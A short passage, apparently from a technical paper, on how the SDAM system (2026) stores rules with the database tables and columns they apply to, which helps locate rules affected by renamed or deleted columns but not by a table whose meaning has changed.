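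Stored queries are easier to update than a model's weights. *SDAM* (2026) stores each rule with the tables and columns it applies to, mainly so that the model does not confuse similar columns. A program could also use this record to find every rule that mentions a renamed or deleted column, then correct or remove the rule. This would not help with the hospital's archive table, where every stored name is still valid and only the table's meaning has changed.
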